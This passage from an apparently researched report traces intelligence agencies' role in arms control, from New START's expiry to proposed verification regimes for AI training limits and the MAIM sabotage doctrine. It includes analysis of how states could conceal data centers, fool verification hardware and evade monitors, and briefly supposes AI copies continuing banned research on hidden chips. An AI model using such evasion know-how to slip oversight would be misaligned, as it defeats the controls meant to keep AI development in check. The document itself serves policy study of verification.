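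Meanwhile, the FSB gained more control over Russian scientists. The Moscow Times (2025) cited a Russian newspaper's early 2025 report on a bill requiring FSB approval for international scientific cooperation. The law took effect on September 1, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *FSB Has Taken Control of Science in russia* (2025). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description of "total control" calls for caution, but the earlier report supports the main point.

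### Redirection in Iraq and Libya

American sponsors still had budgets and staff for redirection after Russia began to lose interest. In 2007 the Energy Department was using six projects from its scientist program to support an American plan to expand civilian nuclear power. It had also extended the program to Iraq and Libya without explicit authorization from Congress.

The work in Iraq began in 2004, the year after the American invasion. By May 2007 the department had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects, on subjects like radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Sandia National Laboratories ran most of them. The projects were short because the country was so dangerous, and Sandia officials acknowledged that most had no commercial potential. Scientists might earn some money for a while but would probably have to look for other work when their projects ended.

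Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programs, and the Energy Department estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had knowledge that posed a risk. The Libyan government kept paying them, so a salary grant would have given them little reason to cooperate. The department instead ran five projects, including one to help a former nuclear research center at Tajura move into desalination and water chemistry. It planned to finish by 2009, but by May 2007 hardly any of the money had reached Libya.

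The State Department hoped its own program for Libyan scientists would show that Libya was returning to the international community. That may have been a bigger incentive than the money for the Libyan government, but individual scientists had less to gain from it. The figures for both countries mostly cover projects and dollars, so they don't measure how many weapons specialists changed careers.

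### Threat reduction without Russia

The American programs continued elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration requested about $880 million for all such work in the former Soviet Union for fiscal year 2013, including $519.1 million for the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program. By then the money was shifting toward border security and countries outside the region. The United States had appropriated more than $13 billion for the programs since 1992.

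The ISTC survived Russia's withdrawal because it had other members and worked in other countries. In 2011, as it negotiated its departure from Moscow, it had about $95 million worth of projects outside Russia, including in Georgia, Belarus and Central Asia. Its sister center in Ukraine had its own founding agreement, so the withdrawal did not close it either.

Recent budget cuts have affected some of the offices that would have to carry out any new agreement. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists cuts at the State Department, the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

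### New START loses its inspectors

By 2015 New START's inspections and data exchanges were the main source of regular American access to Russian nuclear forces. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's verification system, and the United States came to rely on national technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

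Satellites could replace only part of the inspectors' work, because they could not count the warheads on a missile. The State Department said in its annual report that it could not confirm Russian compliance without on-site inspections, according to a hearing transcript from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* cited an estimate that Russia had probably not gone far over the limits. Both statements can be true, because an analyst may think a country is complying without having enough evidence to confirm it.

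In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). *Senate panel witnesses oppose New START extension* (Salem, 2026) reports that former national security officials opposed an extension at a Senate hearing two days before the treaty expired.

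American intelligence agencies had little to gain from the Russian offer. It would have kept the limits, which might have made Russian forces easier to predict, but it would not have restored the inspections or the data. The treaty had provided both, and James Clapper had endorsed it on intelligence grounds in 2010.

#### What expired in February 2026

The agencies did lose one remaining benefit, New START's promise that neither side would interfere with the other's NTM, which was much like the clause in the 1972 agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if something now blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts might suspect that an attack has begun. They might have suspected the same under the treaty, but they could also have pointed to the promise and raised the matter in a joint commission.

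Some of the agencies' duties to Congress ended too. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the Senate had required the executive branch to certify every year that American NTM were good enough to monitor Russian compliance, and to report any sign that Russia was planning a breakout. The certification had given supporters of better satellites a regular chance to argue for them. NTI wants Congress to write such requirements into the annual defense bill, so the reporting can continue without a treaty.

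The agencies still have to monitor Russian missiles, and without inspectors they have more to find out. Their budgets may therefore have changed little when New START expired, and they had already lost inspections, their best source on warhead numbers, in 2020. They could not have done much to save the treaty, since Moscow decided to suspend verification and the White House decided not to answer the Russian offer.

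#### Talks since the expiration

According to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

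On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, which may leave some room for talks. But the leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

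## 2025–2026: Proposals for intelligence agencies to monitor AI agreements

As the last limits on nuclear weapons were running out, researchers drafted agreements on AI that reuse clauses from the old treaties. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

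Their draft mainly limits training, the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs above 10²² and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling is below what companies had already done. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

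### What outsiders can see

Satellites cannot count the arithmetic operations a computer performs, so an intelligence agency would have to rely on other evidence, some of it much easier to observe than the rest.

| Possible subject of a limit | What an outside agency can observe | What it would have trouble learning |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory output, sales records, smuggling | Where chips go after several resales |
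| Data centers | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Whether another kind of building hides one |
| Power use | Substations and transmission lines | What the electricity is for |
| Workloads | Rough patterns in power use, usually with equipment on site | Which model the chips are training or running |
| Research | Publications, hiring, what employees say | Ideas and small experiments |

Data centers with more chips use more power, which makes them easier to find. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, while 16 need about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

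Finding a large data center is much like finding a missile silo, but learning what its chips are doing is like counting the warheads inside the missile, which Richard Helms said in 1971 that no satellite could do. The AI problem is harder in one respect, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning, which the draft allows, and train a forbidden model at night. A missile carried the same warheads from one week to the next, and an inspector could eventually look under the nose cone.

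Negotiators could make it easier to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that would let the chips serve customers but not train large models. This would change the site to suit the monitors, as the Soviets did when they opened garage roofs under the INF Treaty, although somebody would still have to go inside to check the cables.

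### The agencies' part in the proposals

The MIRI draft creates an international technical body to track chips, coordinate inspections and collect declarations, but the body would have no spies. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues argue that an international body with enough intelligence capability of its own would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments afraid of superintelligence would spy on one another anyway. The draft guarantees only the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the technical body receives.

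In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, intelligence has a smaller part. The paper, most of whose authors work at the RAND Corporation, covers rules on large projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
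- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. National intelligence already exists and can work without the other side's cooperation, but it is more adversarial, third countries cannot easily check its findings, and nobody knows how well it would work.

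Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This is reasonable as long as each wants to expose the other's violations. It would fail if both were cheating and preferred to keep quiet, or if either had other reasons to accuse the other.

The first three layers depend on technology that is not ready. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2026 report that barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification, and called that count optimistic. The report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. IFP makes 23 recommendations for making a slowdown possible later, though it does not recommend one now. They include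 a government research program modeled on Project Vela, which developed the satellites that monitored the 1963 test ban.

IFP's twelfth recommendation is that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power unilaterally. The agencies would use intercepted communications, human sources, satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to learn where rivals keep large numbers of chips and what they do with them. This is partly because a monitoring device attached to a known chip cannot detect an undeclared data center. The government may also want a deal before the devices are ready, in which case the agencies would probably play a large part in certifying compliance. SALT developed in a similar order, with spy satellites coming before the treaty.

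*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the part of the MIRI draft that is hardest to monitor. It catalogs 28 mechanisms: eight for secret projects, 12 for organizations that declare themselves, five for declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as having national leaders denounce secret projects, are not verification in the usual sense. The paper lists intelligence gathering twice because monitoring a known company is a different task from discovering an unknown project. An agency can monitor a known company by intercepting communications, looking for payments for chip rentals and recruiting employees. To discover an unknown project, it first has to work out who might be capable of running one.

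### Old clauses on new equipment

Article X of the MIRI draft closely follows the ABM Treaty's promises to use national technical means (NTM) in accordance with international law, not to interfere with them, and not to deliberately hide things from them. But Scher and colleagues define NTM to include cyber and signals collection as well as satellites, which makes the promise not to interfere much harder to interpret.

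Suppose an American agency breaks into the computers of a Chinese data center to see what the chips are training, and a Chinese engineer finds and fixes the flaw it used. The United States could complain that China had interfered with verification, and China could reply that the break-in violated international law and was never protected. Both arguments are plausible under the draft's wording. In 1972 the reference to international law excluded spy planes, which satellites had largely replaced, but in an AI agreement it might exclude one of the few ways to learn about a workload from a distance.

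The draft also leaves out the 1972 exception that let the Soviets keep building submarines under a roof, even though every data center has a roof too. An ordinary roof presumably would not count as "deliberate concealment", but a buried power line might, and the parties would have to decide such cases individually.

If an agency found a suspicious site, its government could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But approval requires consensus on the agreement's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which the inspected state cannot refuse, although Scher notes that no government has ever used it.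 A veto would look suspicious, which an agency might find useful, but the agency would not learn what was in the building.

### What the agencies would gain or lose

| Proposal | Work for intelligence agencies | What they would lose if the agreement ended |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Independent American and Chinese verification | Chip registers, inspection results, the promise of non-interference |
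| Baker and colleagues | One of six layers | Declarations and staff interviews to compare with their own intelligence |
| IFP | Finding and watching foreign computing power, starting now | Nothing at first, because the work does not depend on an agreement |
| Scher | Finding secret projects and watching known ones | Whatever access to researchers and records the parties had granted |

The MIRI draft offers agencies the largest stake. American analysts would receive a list of every Chinese cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, including the type and number of chips, updated at least every 90 days. Inspectors from both countries would also have to be on site and approve any training run above 10²² operations. Satellites could not provide this access, and the agencies would lose it if the agreement collapsed.

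They would also have to accept monitoring of their own data centers, which American agencies did not have to do in 1972. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an agency that analyzes large amounts of intercepted data may own far more. Scher and colleagues recognize that intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any such monitoring. The draft offers them lighter methods that give foreigners less physical access, but it does not exempt them. The head of an American agency might therefore like the Chinese register but still oppose the agreement that provides it.

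IFP's proposal would give intelligence agencies hardly any stake in an AI agreement. IFP proposes that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI form a joint organization focused on Chinese technology, with targets including regulators, company executives, leading researchers and chip firms. The organization would warn of dangerous AI development and detect broken commitments, but it would also look for evasion of export controls, as part of a wider plan to extend the American lead over China. It could keep its staff and budget if there were never an agreement, and might get more money if talks failed. The CIA was in the same position when it monitored SALT and still did that job reasonably well, but the agencies would have no budgetary reason to defend an AI agreement.

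### A hidden data center

North and South, from the earlier example, have now agreed to limit AI training. North secretly puts 10,000 chips in an old aluminum smelter, where heavy power lines will not look unusual. In any month, South has a 30 percent chance of finding them by satellite, a 20 percent chance by investigating chip sales, and a 10 percent chance through a human source. All the numbers are invented.

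If the sources are independent, South misses the site in a given month only if all three fail:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

So it has about a 50 percent chance of finding the site in the first month. If the chance is the same and independent each month, the probability of missing the site for six months is 0.504⁶, or less than 2 percent.

Real sources are unlikely to be independent, because a government that hides a building well will probably also buy its chips through smugglers and vet its staff. For example, half of such projects might be careless, with the three sources having detection chances of 55, 35 and 15 percent, and half might be careful, with each source having a 5 percent chance. The averages would still be 30, 20 and 10 percent, but the combined results would change considerably.

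| Months of searching | Independent sources | Average, if half the projects are careful | Careful projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 14% |
| 3 | 87% | 68% | 37% |
| 6 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | More than 99% | 92% | 84% |

South's director might report the first column while North based its plans on the last. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system as a whole is roughly as good as its weakest part.

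Concealment can also create new opportunities for monitors. A government could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees might talk. Satellites would then be less likely to detect the data center, but human sources would be more likely to, so the calculation that assumes independence would underestimate the overall chance of detection.

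#### False alarms

South must also decide what counts as a detection. Suppose it watches 1,000 sites with heavy power use, one of which hides chips. For each of the other 999, each of South's three sources has a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm each month, independently of the other two. If South investigates whenever any source raises an alarm, it will have about 30 false alarms a month, but the MIRI draft would allow it only 20 inspections a year.

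South could wait until at least two sources agree. If the sources are independent, false alarms fall to about one every three months, but the monthly chance of catching the real site drops from 50 percent to 10 percent. An agency that wanted more money for collection might prefer the looser rule, and one that feared embarrassment the stricter one. False alarms from different sources may also share a cause. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, gives off a lot of heat and buys a lot of electronics, so two sources could easily agree and both be wrong.

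South can respond to an alarm without making an accusation. Baker and colleagues list intermediate steps, such as asking for an explanation, investigating more closely or demanding that a cluster pause temporarily. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The SALT commission sometimes took months, but the delay mattered less because silos also took a long time to build.

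#### Detection time and breakout time

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough to stop a breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the draft's ceiling. The table adds the time for a run 100 times larger, assuming the same speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | When the draft expects countries to have registered such clusters |
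|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The registration schedule follows the time needed to reach the ceiling quite closely, except for the largest clusters. It does not fit the draft's Article V, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The schedule evidently assumes that the smallest clusters will take much longer than that.

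North's 10,000 hidden chips would reach the ceiling in a little over a day, before South had much chance of noticing. The violation would produce a model on roughly the scale of ones that already existed in 2025. The larger run takes 117 days, nearly four months. With independent sources, South would have about a 94 percent chance of finding the site in that time. Against a careful project, the chance is 46 percent. If South waited for two independent sources to agree, the chance would be 34 percent. South would also need some of those four months to persuade its own leaders and confront North.

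Better training methods would make the search harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold a year, while IFP thinks the rate may be tenfold or more. After three years, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need 37 at the slower rate and one at the faster rate. Satellites will not detect so few chips, which is the main argument for restricting research as well as computing.

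### Research on a few chips

Restrictions on research are much harder to check. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a researcher could do much of this work on unmonitored equipment.

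Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and testing them at scale takes more chips. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the training code run on monitored clusters and look for methods nobody has seen before. A secret team might invent something on eight chips, but to test it at scale they would need either a monitored data center, where inspectors might recognize the new method, or a large secret one. Intelligence agencies could then concentrate on finding hidden data centers, which is somewhat easier than finding every small experiment.

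Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge, and expects them to become more important as AI systems take over research. A covert project now needs chips and rare human experts. If AI can do the experts' work, the project will need only the chips, and an agency will have fewer people to recruit, interview or overhear. Baker and colleagues note that some people would probably remain, including managers and the workers who build and maintain the data center. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many such workers.

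Both papers rate whistleblowing highly because it is cheap and needs no new technology. Scher suggests as a model an American program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report securities fraud. The MIRI draft would also have countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An intelligence agency would welcome the information, but the whistleblower's own government might see the asylum offer as an invitation to defect, and Scher and colleagues admit that paying whistleblowers could look that way.

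### Paying AI researchers to do something else

The MIRI draft would put some people out of work, and its Article IX would let the United States and China interview AI researchers and monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for monitoring employment and for offering money as well as imposing penalties.

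The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708, from which they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Probably hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A broader count, based on attendance at the main conferences, is about 70,000. Governments have supported a group that large before, since the ISTC had given grants to 73,152 people by 2009.

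Pay is a bigger problem. ISTC grants paid roughly $280 per person per month, which was attractive when Russian institute salaries were about $100. The draft has no figures for AI researchers' pay, but leading companies compete hard for them. If 5,000 researchers earned an average of $400,000 and a program replaced half of that, it would cost $1 billion a year, over four times what the ISTC committed to projects between 1994 and October 1999. Governments could afford this if they really feared extinction, but they could not expect a modest grant to change anyone's plans the way it could in Russia in 1995.

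Many researchers would not need a grant, because they have better alternatives than Soviet bomb designers had. The draft lets companies keep running existing models and encourages work on narrow uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A researcher could move to one of these fields and keep most of a good salary. However, someone who builds medical AI would also keep the skills, the colleagues and perhaps the chips needed for forbidden research. Arzamas-16 had a similar problem, because physicists with part-time grants stayed in practice as weapons designers.

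Under the MIRI draft, each country would ban the restricted research at home. The law would therefore help in a way it did not in Russia, where designing warheads for the government remained a legal and respected job. Scher guesses that a ban could reduce the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess is most plausible for people working at companies and universities. It is of little use for predicting the effort in a secret government project, whose staff would be breaking the agreement on their own government's orders.

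The ISTC shows that governments can pay scientists, but it is a weak precedent for monitoring where they work. Its auditors could not see what a scientist did outside his project, and a similar American program relied on participants' own accounts of their weapons experience, which their institutes and ministries certified. A government hiding an AI project could certify its researchers' jobs just as easily. Scher and colleagues caution that their precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work.

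Grants also do nothing about AI systems that carry out research. Scher expects such systems to do a substantial share of the work by the time any agreement takes effect. If an agreement started late, thousands of researchers might accept grants to stop their work while copies of a model continued it on hidden chips.

### What exists now

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI training or research, and private researchers wrote all four proposals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help explain an accident quickly, but each government decides what to report through it.

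IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to work on shared guidelines for managing the risks of rapid AI progress. It also wants them to start discussing which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would audit each other or use a third party. These would be early steps. By comparison, satellites could already count silos when the Verification Panel began work, almost three years before Nixon signed the SALT agreements.

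Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said AI should remain under human control. As of early December 2026, no published text from either meeting appears to assign verification to an intelligence agency or to anyone else.

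## 2025–2026: Whether AI sabotage capabilities could be turned to monitoring

Intelligence agencies and military cyber units can sabotage a rival's AI project as well as monitor it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China are already in a standoff, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because each could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

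Governments that build up the staff and tools for AI sabotage might later want to use them to monitor an agreement. During the Cold War, governments similarly used spy satellites and missile officers to monitor arms agreements. Unlike those satellites, sabotage tools could also damage the systems they monitor.

### Deterrence by sabotage

According to the argument for MAIM, a state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else's, including their nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop any project to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could stop it, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and its owners would still have to worry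 about hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understood this would not attempt such a project.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. A state therefore has to act on a prediction of what someone else's project will produce, so it depends heavily on intelligence. The paper's escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and strikes on data centers or power plants to wider hostilities.

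Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement spying with inspections, and argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. Inspections could show that a data center only runs consumer services and is not worth attacking. They compare such inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. They also suggest that an AI system could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though they call this idea speculative.

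Monitoring is part of MAIM, but it does not replace sabotage. The paper recommends using espionage, verification, sabotage and "joint off-switches" together. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja write that verification could eventually "supplement" the agencies' own spying and sabotage. They expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason.

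### The observability objection

MAIM works only if each country can tell what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

Agencies may be watching chips and data centers, which are visible, when a better algorithm may matter more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also be too fast for agencies to collect and understand the evidence, and the work is spread across many companies and sites. The spying itself may cause a crisis, since an agency that can see how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the rival's methods.

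Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistakenly concluding that it is racing toward superintelligence. They might also miss a new design that put China ahead.

Invented numbers show how easily fear could lead to a mistaken attack. Suppose that failing to stop a real bid for dominance would cost South 100 units, while sabotaging a harmless project would cost it 20. If *p* is the probability that North's bid is real, sabotage looks worthwhile when

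*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 20,

or whenever *p* is above one-sixth. South would sometimes attack projects that it thought were probably harmless. If it feared conquest or extinction and put the loss at 1,000 units, it would attack at any probability above about 2 percent. Satellite photographs could rarely reassure South that much, though a thorough inspection might.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think that frightened states would attack anyway, and that agreed escalation steps and inspections would make such attacks less likely. They also point out that the agencies' job already includes spying on rival technology and preparing to disrupt it. They say most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

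The first reply is right that abandoning MAIM would not make Chinese data centers any easier to see. But a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful estimate than one that has made no such promise. How much this matters depends on whether governments would attack even without such a doctrine, and there is no direct evidence on that.

Researchers also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM lacks one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States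 has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on it would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for the people doing the monitoring, who need to know what to look for. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted fully automated AI research by 2028, and that each new generation of models has taken over more of the work. An agency watching from outside might see no sudden change when the last human researcher stopped making decisions. The limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is also hard to monitor, but two governments could at least agree on what it means.

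### What a sabotage capability consists of

A saboteur first has to locate a project, understand it and gain access to it. For example, the United States and Israel reportedly used a program called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, and its makers needed to know a great deal about the plant before they could damage it. The table breaks down this work in general terms.

| Part of the capability | What a saboteur needs | What a monitor could use |
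|---|---|---|
| Locating a project | The site, its power supply and its chips | Almost all of it |
| Understanding it | Its purpose, its progress and its weak points | Everything but the weak points |
| Gaining access | A way into its networks or a source on its staff | The records this reveals, at the risk of looking like an attacker |
| Disrupting it | A way to make it fail | Experience for testing monitoring equipment |

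Finding a hidden data center from its power lines and chip purchases would take nearly the same work for monitoring as for sabotage. The work starts to differ when analysts study the project itself, because a monitor needs to know whether it breaks a limit, while a saboteur needs to know which failure would delay it longest.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why a rival would accept some of these skills more readily than others. She judges monitoring technologies partly by how much they reveal without the other side's consent. Satellites photograph military bases whether or not a treaty exists, so using the pictures to check compliance creates no new danger for the country being photographed. Locating an AI project from outside has the same advantage.

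She also asks whether a state has demonstrable control, meaning that it can control what its monitors collect and prove this to the other side. Such control is easy to show with a fixed camera, because both countries can check where it points and how sharp its pictures are. It is harder with a human inspector, because a host can confiscate notes but cannot find out what the inspector remembers. It is hardest for an agency that has secretly entered a computer network, which cannot prove what it copied or left behind without revealing how it got in. This last example extends her argument but follows closely from what she says about secret technology.

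Vaynman's third concern is concealment. A technology can make agreements harder by helping a country hide violations, or make inspections safer by helping it hide unrelated secrets. AI may do both. She expected it to help agencies sort through satellite images and to help governments fake the images and reports they sent to monitors. Her examples date from 2021, but much better AI should make both uses more important.

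Agencies could not rely on the safest skills alone. According to *Dual Use Deception*, an article in *International Organization*, states need a higher chance of detection when a military technology is hard to distinguish from its civilian counterpart. They can get it through better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. AI chips are an extreme case because they can do permitted and forbidden work equally well, so an agency that has located them will also want to see what they are running.

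### The case for conversion

The best argument for turning saboteurs into monitors is that monitoring has to be done and few people know how to do it. A government that waited for an agreement before training monitors might have to start with almost none, whereas people who had spent years working out how to find and enter foreign AI projects could begin at once.

Their employers would also have less reason to oppose an agreement. A unit responsible for AI sabotage would lose its budget and staff if a treaty only banned the work, but could keep both if the treaty gave it monitoring to do. The closest precedent is the On-Site Inspection Agency, which gave missile officers a new use for their knowledge after a treaty banned their missiles.

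Saboteurs also know how projects try to hide, and they have had to hide their own work from the projects' defenders. Someone with this experience might notice that a data center's power records were too regular to be real, or that its declared staff was too small to run it. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, needed the same kind of knowledge.

#### Breaking the equipment before someone else does

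The ability to disrupt a project may be the hardest skill for a monitor to replace. People will want to fool any device that checks what AI chips are doing. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to help look for ways to cheat at a pilot data center designed for verification. It also proposes a competition in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements. A team could win a prize by cheating without detection or by proving that another team had cheated.

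Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show what such testers would be up against. They describe a security processor that would sit in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip and let its owner prove how the chip had behaved. Among many other checks, they suggest thoroughly examining about one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker had tampered with *n* devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be

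1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That gives a 63 percent chance of detection if 1,000 devices are tampered with, about 10 percent for 100, and 0.1 percent for one. A single device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. Sampling can catch large-scale tampering, but to stop an attacker who needs only a few devices, the designers have to find the flaw first, a task well suited to people who break into computers for a living.

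The proposals support only parts of this case, and none recommends that a government turn a sabotage unit into a monitoring agency.

| Part of the case | Basis |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies should look for foreign computing power | IFP proposes it |
| They should report suspected violations to an international body | Aarne and Petrie expect it |
| They should test verification systems for weaknesses | IFP proposes it |
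| Inspections should supplement sabotage | Hendrycks and Khoja propose it |
| Sabotage staff could move into monitoring jobs | Inference from the On-Site Inspection Agency |
| Keeping a mission and a budget would make a sabotage unit less hostile to an agreement | Inference from the history of SALT and the inspection agency |

The last inference is the weakest. American intelligence agencies never became a lobby for SALT. The On-Site Inspection Agency did depend on treaties, but it was new and had no older sabotage mission to return to if the treaties failed.

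### Why a monitor can look like an attacker

Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a cyber unit preparing an attack often has to enter the target's network well in advance, study it and design the attack specifically for it. Governments also enter foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as learning about attacks that others are planning. Both kinds of intrusion look much the same to the country that discovers them, which may decide that an attack is coming and try to strike first.

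According to a review in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a scholarly discussion of Buchanan's book, the same software that a state uses for espionage can easily serve for an attack. An agency could truthfully say that it had entered a data center only to count training operations, but its government could order it to use that access for another purpose overnight.

An agency that intends only to monitor a system can still damage it by accident. In a Defense One (2017) interview, Buchanan recalled Edward Snowden's claim that a botched spying operation caused an internet outage in Syria in 2012, though Buchanan said it was hard to know whether this was true. If something similar happened during an AI training run, the owner would probably suspect sabotage. Training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a company that found a foreign agency in its network after such a failure might blame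 the agency for its own bug.

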